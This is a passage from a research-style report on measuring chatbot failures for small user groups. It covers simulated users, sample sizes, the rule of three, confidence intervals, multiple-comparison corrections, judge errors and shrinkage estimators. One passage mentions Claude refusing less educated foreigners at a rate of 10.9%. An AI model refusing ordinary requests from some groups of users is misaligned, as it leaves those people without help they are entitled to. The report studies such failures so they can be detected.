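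In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three older models to speak as African Americans in an interview about their lives. Many of the stories involved absent fathers, gangs, or escape through basketball or the army. The models also got the grammar wrong. One used "ain't" about three times as often as real speakers, while another hardly used it at all. Training data may be one cause. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), 51% of the texts with features of African American English in one widely used collection were probably not written by native speakers.

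Models can avoid caricaturing a group. When Sandoval and colleagues gave them suitable instructions and real examples, Black Americans rated the results about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. But simulated users can sound authentic and still be too similar to one another. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models understated the variety within groups (*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, 2024). In the study by Kirk and colleagues, this was worst in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most. A group of near-identical simulated patients could easily leave out the few people a chatbot would fail.

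Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customers a typical first name and a city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya. Even the improvement for India is doubtful, because the overall success rate with simulated Indian customers rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with real ones. The researchers also regrouped the tasks by difficulty after changing the prompt, which can itself change the calibration error. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

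### Better simulators for small groups

Training a simulator on real conversations can make it more like a user than giving it instructions does. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations. UserLM, a small model trained to write like a user, matched people's goals, feedback and message length best, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from a collection it had trained on. On the airline and shopping tasks used by Zhou and colleagues, it scored 62 out of 100 for similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76, and one set of people compared with another scored 93. A newer version, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), repeats itself about as often as real users do, while prompted models repeat themselves more.

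This approach needs conversations from the group in question, which are scarce for small groups. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by training a small model on the work of 200 learners of English, then adapting a separate copy to each of 15 others. They scored how closely the errors in the simulated essays matched each learner's own. The trained copies scored 0.56, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4 with instructions. This modest improvement was measured on essays, not on requests for help.

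Simulations of people with health problems often have much weaker validation. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) had 14 participants, several of whom had cared for someone with dementia, rate 112 replies for realism. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) had nine people who knew about treating substance use disorder judge the simulated patients. Experts can notice when a simulated patient talks like a textbook, but they can't tell whether it would trigger a chatbot's failures as often as real patients do. *PSI-Bench* (2026) goes further by comparing simulated patients with depression against data from real people.

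The most useful check is to have people and simulated users do the same tasks and to report results separately for each group, as Seshadri and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues suggest a less expensive version, in which evaluators use simulated users to compare many models, then have people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For a small group, those people have to include enough of its members.

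### Paid panels and consented logs

Testing with people can be inexpensive. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average, which comes to about £5,500 for all 530. Recruiting the right people is harder. A panel that size would include about five people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so evaluators have to look for them specifically. Seshadri and colleagues still found only 22 older speakers of African American English, and in Nigeria they had to recruit through participants' contacts because the platform they used elsewhere had too few people there. All their participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the panel missed people with limited English, who may have the most trouble with a chatbot.

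Logs show what people ask when nobody has given them a task. WildChat, the public collection that Huang used, comes from people who received free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that such collections contain little information about who the users are, and Liu and colleagues caution that they may not reflect how people use chatbots today. A panel whose members agree to share their chat histories and answer a few questions about themselves would avoid the first problem. Researchers studying sycophancy have already done something similar on a small scale, collecting two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students.

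An evaluator can also send the first message from an old log to a new model, which puts nobody at risk. This works less well for the rest of the conversation, because the user's later messages were replies to a different model.

### Testing on people at risk

The shopping study posed little risk, and participants could leave at any time. A person in a suicidal crisis may not be able to weigh the risks of taking part, and a bad answer could do serious harm before anyone steps in. Deliberately letting an untested chatbot talk to that person would be hard to justify.

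Liu and colleagues warn that simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups and lead to false conclusions. A developer who relies only on simulations might then release a chatbot that fails the people it was never tested with. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first using simulated patients to rule out clearly unsafe models, then asking clinicians and people who have recovered from a similar crisis to write realistic messages and judge the replies. This way, nobody has to seek help from the chatbot while in danger. If a live trial is still necessary, a trained person should follow the conversations and be able to take over.

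## How many conversations does it take to detect a failure in a small group?

An evaluator who tests a group directly may need only about 40 conversations per version to detect a large rise in its failure rate. Detecting the same rise in the average across all users can take about 43,000. An evaluator needs more conversations with the group to rule out a rare failure, about 300 with no failures to conclude that the group's failure rate is below 1%. Well-known safety benchmarks have between 250 and 2,100 prompts for all users together.

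### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a model has 50 conversations with dyslexic users without a failure. Its failure rate with this group may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, 50 conversations without a failure would happen 36% of the time, so the result can't rule out 2%. At 6%, it would happen only 4.5% of the time.

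The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty clean conversations give a limit of about 6%, and 300 give a limit of 1%. Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age.

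The 300 conversations have to come from the group. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random sample needs about 30,000 conversations to include 300 from the group. A random sample would need about 430,000 conversations to include 300 from the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A model can also have a failure rate below the permitted limit and still not pass the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 conversations. One failure raises the number of conversations needed to about 470. A developer who expects a few failures should plan a larger test from the start.

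### Error bars for small samples

When some conversations do fail, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate and put an error bar around it. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new conversations:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 15 failures in 300 conversations, the estimate is 5%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many conversations.

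*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this standard error next to every score. But the formula works badly for small samples. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests where the true score was known. The usual 95% intervals contained that score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a test finds no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the failure rate is zero.

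With one failure in 20 conversations, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6% and is just as easy to compute with standard software. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, along with Bayesian methods.

### Comparing two failure rates

Evaluators often want to know whether a model fails one group more than another, or whether a new version is worse than the old one. A test can report a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning they detect a real difference of a chosen size four times out of five.

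With *n* conversations in each group, the standard error of the difference between two failure rates is

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

The test reports a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true one, so the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for the test to succeed 80% of the time. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

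*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For failure rates of 1% and 3%, this is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 770 conversations in each group. The table gives rounded results for other differences.

| Failure rates compared | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 11% | 90 |
| 1% and 21% | 40 |

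(The formula gives 35 for the last row, but it is slightly too optimistic when one group is likely to have no failures at all.)

With 100 conversations per group, an evaluator would detect the difference between failure rates of 1% and 3% less than one time in five. The measured gap would have to reach almost 4 percentage points to count as significant, so any gap the test detected would look about twice its true size.

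*Phantom Gains* (2026) gives an example from safety testing. A test with 10 harmful prompts seemed to show that a model's refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points as it trained on its own outputs. The result didn't hold up with 50 prompts, but even that test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about whether this kind of training makes the model less safe.

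A group can also be so small that no result would be convincing. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate this for systems that accept or reject people. If a system rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members before rejecting all of them would be statistically significant. A higher failure rate in a group is easier to detect when failures are normally rare. If a model normally fails in 1% of conversations, two or more failures in 20 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A small sample can therefore reveal a severe problem, but 20 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

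### Why the average needs so many more conversations

Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations with each user. A new version still fails at that rate for 99% of users, but fails in 21% of conversations with the remaining 1%, a small group. The average failure rate rises from 1.0% to 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 21% = 1.2%.

Detecting a rise in the average failure rate from 1.0% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 conversations with each version. Each set would include about 430 conversations from the small group, with roughly 4 failures under the old version and 90 under the new one. That difference would be overwhelming evidence, but an evaluator who didn't know which conversations came from the group would see only the small change in the average.

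| | Group is 1% of users | Group is 0.1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Look only at the average | 43,000 | 3.9 million |
| Sample users at random, but record who is in the group | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Test the group directly | 40 | 40 |

The figures are numbers of conversations per version. If the group is a tenth as large, the average changes a tenth as much, and detecting that change takes about a hundred times as many conversations. The 1% group needs more conversations mostly because users are chosen at random, but recording group membership still cuts the number by a factor of ten.

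Sometimes no amount of data would reveal the failure in the overall average. If the new version also reduced failures for everyone else from 1% to 0.8%, the average would stay at 1.0%, even though the small group's failure rate had risen twentyfold.

Evaluators can detect a smaller change in the average by giving both versions the same prompts. Miller recommends this because some prompts are hard for any model, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes that source of noise. If the new version repeated all of the old version's failures and added failures only in the small group, about 4,000 prompts would be enough to notice the change in the average. Real failures are partly random, so evaluators would need more than that.

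### Testing twenty groups at once

An evaluator who compares 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the model treats them all identically. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each comparison has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

A stricter threshold requires more data. The multiplier in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to 14.9, so detecting a difference between 1% and 3% takes about 1,460 conversations instead of 770. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 groups, and correcting for that many would raise the requirement to about 2,300 conversations per group. The correction up to triples the conversations needed for each comparison, but the number of groups increases the total far more. Testing all 1,024 would take about 2.4 million conversations per version.

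False discovery control is a less strict alternative. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups that the test flags. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, starts with each group's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true rates were equal. It ranks the *m* groups from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the group at rank *k* with a limit of

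*k* / *m* × 5%

It then finds the last group in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that group and all those above it. The table shows five of the 20 groups in an invented example. The other 15 have p-values above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
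| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for finding groups to investigate further, because a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test, while a missed group may continue to be harmed. Bonferroni makes more sense if a single flagged group would stop a release.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to audit models that predict disease in synthetic patients, across 15 traits such as income and insurance. How often a trait showed a significant gap correlated with the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.56), but more strongly with its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect for that trait (0.78). A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which groups had enough data.

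No correction helps a group with hardly any data. Gender, age and ethnicity split Herlihy and colleagues' set of 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Even if a model made no errors with 25 patients, its true error rate could be as high as 11%.

### Several conversations with one person

The calculations so far treat every conversation as independent. But ten conversations with one person tend to resemble each other, because the person has the same dialect, illness or way of asking each time. The tenth conversation then adds less information than a conversation with someone new.

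The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's conversations are. It is 0 if every member of the group has the same risk of a failure, and 1 if some members have a failure every time and the rest never do. If each person has *m* conversations, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. It is roughly the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative. The table assumes 300 clean conversations, ten from each of 30 people.

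| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% |

Additional conversations with the same people soon stop helping. At ρ = 0.5, 30 people can never provide more information than 60 independent conversations, however many conversations they have. For a fixed number of conversations, an evaluator should recruit as many different people as possible. This matters for small panels such as the 22 older speakers of African American English in the shopping study, who completed four tasks each.

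Typical values of ρ vary by field. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.2 for studies of whole classes. Conversations with one person may well be more alike than the results of students in one class, so evaluators shouldn't assume that these values apply to chatbots.

Test questions can be related too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with maths problems built from templates, where variants differ only in details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much smaller for programming tasks from the same software project,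 where the correlation ρ was only about 0.04.

Standard methods for correcting this problem estimate ρ from the test itself, which works poorly with only a few templates or people. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results on other questions. Widening the intervals accordingly brought their coverage back to 93–98% for ordinary scores. An evaluator testing a small group could estimate ρ from a pilot study and widen the intervals in the same way.

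Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated. In Broadwater's tests, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failures in three runs, while several prompts failed every time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model answered 328 harmful prompts five times each, for a total of 1,640 answers, and four of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The rate that matters to users is the rate per answer, but readers can't calculate it because the report does not give the number of harmful answers.

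Repeating prompts is still useful, because one run may not be typical. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each harmful prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for about 95%. But repeats only average out the randomness in the model's answers, so they can't make up for too few prompts or too few people.

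### Finding users in a rare state

To test a model on real conversations with people in crisis, a developer first has to find those people. Suppose 0.07% of users are in a particular kind of crisis. An automated screen detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
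|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flagged users, or about 6%, are in crisis. The screen is accurate, but so many users are not in crisis that a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true cases. For half of the flagged users to be true cases, the specificity would have to be about 99.94%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its estimates and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

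False alarms also make the model's failures harder to detect. If 6% of flagged users are actually in crisis, and the model fails people in crisis 30% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, its failure rate among flagged users is 0.06 × 30% + 0.94 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Distinguishing 2.7% from 1% takes nearly 1,000 conversations in each group, compared with about 25 for distinguishing 30% from 1%.

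Clinicians could solve much of this by checking the flagged conversations. To find 25 people in crisis, they would have to review about 420 flagged users, which is manageable. But they would never see the people the screen had missed. If those people gave only subtle signs of distress, the chatbot may have missed them too, and the measured failure rate would then be too low.

Screening errors also distort estimates of how many people are in crisis. In this example, the screen flags 1.06% of users, 15 times the true share. A standard formula can correct for this:

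true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0106 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.07%. But a small error in the specificity would change this result a lot. If the developer believed the specificity was 98.95% instead of 99%, the estimate would fall to 0.01%. To estimate how common a rare state is, the developer therefore needs to know precisely how often the screen wrongly flags healthy people.

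### When the judge makes mistakes

An LLM judge that looks for failures has the same weakness as a screen for rare states. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures but marks 5% of good answers as failures. It would report a true failure rate of 1% as 5.9%, and a true rate of 3% as 7.6%.

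The judge's errors shrink the gap from 2 points to 1.7 and add noise to both measurements, so detecting the gap takes about 3,400 conversations per group instead of 770.

Lee and colleagues use the same correction formula as in the crisis example. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, and widen the error bar to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers were enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for accuracy scores but much too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

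The judge may also be less accurate for one group than for another, which biases comparisons between them. If it wrongly marks 5% of good answers as failures for most users but 8% for dialect speakers, a model that performs equally well for both groups will appear to fail dialect speakers about 3 percentage points more often. Evaluators therefore need human labels from each group they want to compare, which is expensive for small groups.

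### How large are current benchmarks?

Kaur compared eight safety test sets with the sample sizes that different claims require. The table covers four of them. The first limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible if a model never fails during the test. The last two columns assume that a group with 1% of users also accounts for 1% of the prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Upper limit for all users | Prompts from the group | Upper limit for the group |
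|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 3 | 63% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 4 | 53% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 5 | 45% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 21 | 13% |

The same perfect score on AdvBench rules out an overall failure rate above about 0.6%, but the rate in the small group could still be 45%. It could be even higher if the benchmark doesn't represent the group at all. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a high score doesn't show how a model would behave in a conversation.

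The benchmarks are also too small for many comparisons between models. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, even a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time, depending on which of the eight test sets is used. A standard two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time.

Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing benchmarks, which are large enough to study common failures but far too small for rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence.

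This argument depends on the test prompts resembling real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Some of this difference is deliberate, since these benchmarks imitate people who want to misuse a model. But finding no failures on such prompts doesn't put an upper limit on how often the model fails a person with dementia who asks about medicines.

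The right error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Error bars for the second are wider because they account for which questions happened to be chosen. An evaluator who tests 40 people from a group wants to learn about the whole group, and so needs the wider error bar.

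Many researchers report no error bars. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A test built for one particular group can be large enough to detect a failure. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each type of crisis. With 1,000 conversations per model version, an evaluator could reliably detect a rise in failures from 8% to about 12% on those test cases. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, so that it can detect a 3-point difference between two models that answer the same questions. Building a test that large for every group evaluators might worry about would be far harder.

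*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved, instead of reporting that it has no problem. Evaluators should publish the number of cases in each group, the error bars and the smallest difference they could have detected. If they suspect harm but can't collect enough cases, they can look for other evidence, such as how the system makes decisions and what information it uses about people.

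## What can be learned when a group's sample is very small?

Twenty conversations with a group can reveal a severe problem but can't show exactly how bad it is. The simplest remedy is to recruit more members of the group. If that isn't possible, evaluators can combine the group's results with data from other groups. This usually makes the estimate more accurate, but if the model fails the group unusually often, it can make the group's failure rate look almost normal.

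### Recruiting more of the group than its share

Suppose an evaluator can run 2,000 conversations, and a group makes up 1% of users. The model fails in 10% of conversations with this group and 1% of those with everyone else. The table compares a random sample with one in which the group makes up 15% of conversations.

| | Random sample | Oversampled group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the group | 20 | 300 |
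| Conversations with everyone else | 1,980 | 1,700 |
| Standard error of the group failure rate | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Standard error of the average failure rate | 0.23 points | 0.24 points |

Oversampling makes the group's result about four times as precise and barely reduces the precision of the average. But dividing all failures by all conversations would give an average failure rate of 2.35%, which is too high because the group is overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its true share of users corrects this: 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%.

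To correct for uneven sampling, evaluators can weight each conversation by one divided by its probability of selection, but they often don't know that probability. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, note that human graders often see a conversation because someone complained or a filter flagged it. They simulated this problem with PRISM, a collection of 68,371 chatbot responses rated by the people who received them. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples did not reduce the error, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

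### Borrowing from other groups

Some groups are too hard to recruit. The evaluator can then use shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate for a small group towards a more stable one, such as the pooled rate for all groups:

estimate = λ × group's measured rate + (1 − λ) × pooled rate

λ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

The variance between groups measures how much their true failure rates differ, and the sampling variance is the square of the measured rate's standard error. The weight on the group's own result, λ, is close to 1 if groups differ a lot or the sample is large, and close to 0 if groups are similar or the sample is tiny.

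Suppose a model fails in 3 of 20 conversations with a group, which is 15%. The pooled rate is 2%, and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance between groups is 0.03² = 0.0009, and the sampling variance at the pooled rate is 0.02 × 0.98 / 20 = 0.00098. The weight on the group's own rate, λ, is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00098), or about 0.48. The group's estimated failure rate is therefore 0.48 × 15% + 0.52 × 2%, or about 8%.

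| Failures | Measured rate | λ | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 20 | 15% | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| 15 in 100 | 15% | 0.82 | 12.7% |
| 45 in 300 | 15% | 0.93 | 14.1% |

Some small groups will have bad results by luck, which is a reason to discount a result of 15%. If 20 groups all had a true failure rate of 2%, there would be a 13% chance that at least one of them had three or more failures in 20 conversations.

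The evaluator has to estimate the variance between groups from the results. In this example, the measured rates of groups with 20 conversations each would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves about 0.0009 (0.043² − 0.00098), which corresponds to a real standard deviation of 3 points between groups. If the groups' results differ no more than chance would predict, λ is zero and every group's estimate is the pooled rate.

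Calculating the sampling variance from the group's own 15% instead of the pooled 2% would cut λ to 0.12 and the estimate to 3.6%. With the same method, a group with no failures would have a sampling variance of zero, so its estimated failure rate would be 0%, however few conversations it had. Herlihy and colleagues pool the variance across groups because estimates from each small group alone are unreliable. A full Bayesian calculation, which assumes that the groups' rates follow a beta distribution, supports using the pooled rate here. It gives an estimate of 8.4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%.

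### Using what groups have in common

The basic formula pulls every group towards the same rate, but groups that share a trait may have similar failure rates. For example, the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes test set share traits with many of its other patients.

Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, predicts each group's result from its individual traits, their full combination, and other facts, such as how often patients had been in hospital. A penalty limits the influence of any of these on the prediction unless there is good evidence for it. With no penalty, the prediction for each group is its own measured result, while a very large penalty gives all groups the same prediction. The method chooses the penalty that best predicts held-out data.

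Herlihy and colleagues drew repeated samples of 5,000 from almost 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with those from the full data. Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The basic shrinkage formula did nearly as well, so most of the benefit doesn't require a complicated method.

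*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also combines the effects of single traits with an effect for each full combination. It estimates from the data how much each kind of effect varies between groups. It can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model. Those organisations need to share only each group's average result and size, plus an estimate of the variance, not conversations.

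Khodak and colleagues compared SureMap with separate estimates for each group, the pooled average, an older shrinkage formula and structured regression. SureMap was the most accurate on the diabetes data and on a task in which Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes from census records. On speech recognition, it did about as well as the older formula. SureMap helped more when it shared data across datasets. It typically halved the error of separate estimates for an income model tested on 50 US states and territories, and cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on 20 sets of speech recordings.

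Most of SureMap's advantage came from the overall average and the effects of single traits, which is a problem if a failure appears only when traits combine. Claude's high refusal rate for less educated foreigners was such a failure. Adding the separate effects of education and nationality would have predicted a rate of only about 3% to 4%, not the actual 10.9%, assuming that Claude also rarely refused highly educated Americans.

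Combinations of traits can also matter a great deal in other data on chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often Americans judged two models to be tied. Interactions between traits explained 7% of the variation across groups defined by age and politics, but 41% across groups defined by age and ethnicity. Each group had at least 170 observations. With 20, such effects would be much harder to tell from chance.

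### Have evaluators used these methods for language model safety?

Researchers have applied shrinkage to language models since 2024, but mostly to measure accuracy or user satisfaction. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses related Bayesian models for tests with fewer than 20 results each. It groups results by type of task, such as coding or reasoning, rather than by type of user. Uppadhyay and colleagues come closer to grouping by user, with a similar model of accuracy gaps between languages. Many of their combinations of language and benchmark had only one result.

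The nearest example in safety, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), used Bayesian models to study how age, gender and ethnicity affected people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The ratings show how groups judge the same conversation, not how often a chatbot fails each group. None of these studies estimates a chatbot's rate of harmful behaviour for small groups of users. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes such models as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

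Kawano and colleagues developed the most direct successor to structured regression and SureMap, and tested it on two datasets with known answers. In the first, they estimated how accurately Microsoft's phi-4 model performed 34 types of task, using a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points without shrinkage, and pulling every result towards the same average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the method also used earlier models' results on each question and information about which task types belonged together.

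In the second, they used the PRISM ratings to estimate user satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. An LLM judge's scores correlated only weakly with individual ratings (0.40) but very closely with the averages for the 63 combinations (0.93). The best method used these scores and facts such as response length. For the combinations with the least data, it cut the average width of the intervals from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale.

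An evaluator could do the same by adjusting a group's measured failure rate towards the rate that a judge predicts for that group, instead of the rate for all users. This would work badly if the judge missed the group's failures, as the automated classifiers missed most of the harmful responses in DisaBench.

### What if the group really is different?

The main objection to shrinkage is that it lowers the estimated failure rate of the kind of group the evaluator is looking for. A developer might decide not to release a model that fails any group more than 10% of the time. The group with 3 failures in 20 would exceed this limit at its measured rate of 15% but pass at the shrunken rate of 8%. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is.

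Shrinkage reduces the overall error across groups, but not necessarily the error for each group. In the example, it would cut the typical error for a group with a true failure rate of 2% from 3.1 points to 1.5. For a group with a true rate of 20%, the typical error would rise from 8.9 points to 10.3, and the average estimate would be only about 11%.

The published tests provide little evidence about this danger because they mainly report errors averaged over many groups, which can hide a very bad estimate for one of them. Khodak and colleagues also left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data because they had no reliable true value to compare those groups' estimates with.

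A report can publish both the measured and the shrunken estimates with their intervals. In the example, the measured rate is 15%, with a Wilson interval from 5% to 36%, and the shrunken estimate is 8%, with an interval from 2% to 19%. Comparing the two shows how much the conclusion depends on assuming that this group resembles the others. The upper end of either interval would justify further testing before release.

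Another option is to change the basic formula's assumption that groups' true rates are normally distributed, which makes extreme groups almost impossible. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, allows for a few of them. The Laplace distribution corresponds to the penalty in structured regression. In its simplest form, this method moves each result towards the pooled rate by up to a fixed number of points, 4.6 in this example, instead of by a fixed proportion.

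| Failures in 20 conversations | Measured rate | Estimate, normal distribution | Estimate, Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The Laplace version removes small differences and preserves large ones, which suits a search for a few badly served groups. It would still hide a moderate problem, such as a true failure rate of 5%. SureMap, which assumes a normal distribution, was more accurate than structured regression on two datasets, but the methods also differ in how they set their parameters. That comparison can't show which distribution is better for finding an extreme group.

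Medicine has the same problem when a drug trial includes few patients of a certain age or ethnicity. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulatory guidance has proposed shrinkage for such subgroups, and evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that it can predict results better than standard methods. But a chatbot evaluator can often collect more data on the group that looks unusual, which is much harder to do in a finished drug trial.

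### Choosing where to test next

Adaptive testing uses early results to decide which groups to test further. Suppose an evaluator can run 2,000 conversations across 20 groups. An equal split gives each group 100. The evaluator could instead start with 20 per group, then divide the remaining 1,600 among the five groups with the most worrying results, giving those groups 340 each. For a failure rate of 5%, this would reduce the standard error of each of those groups' estimated rates from 2.2 percentage points to 1.2.

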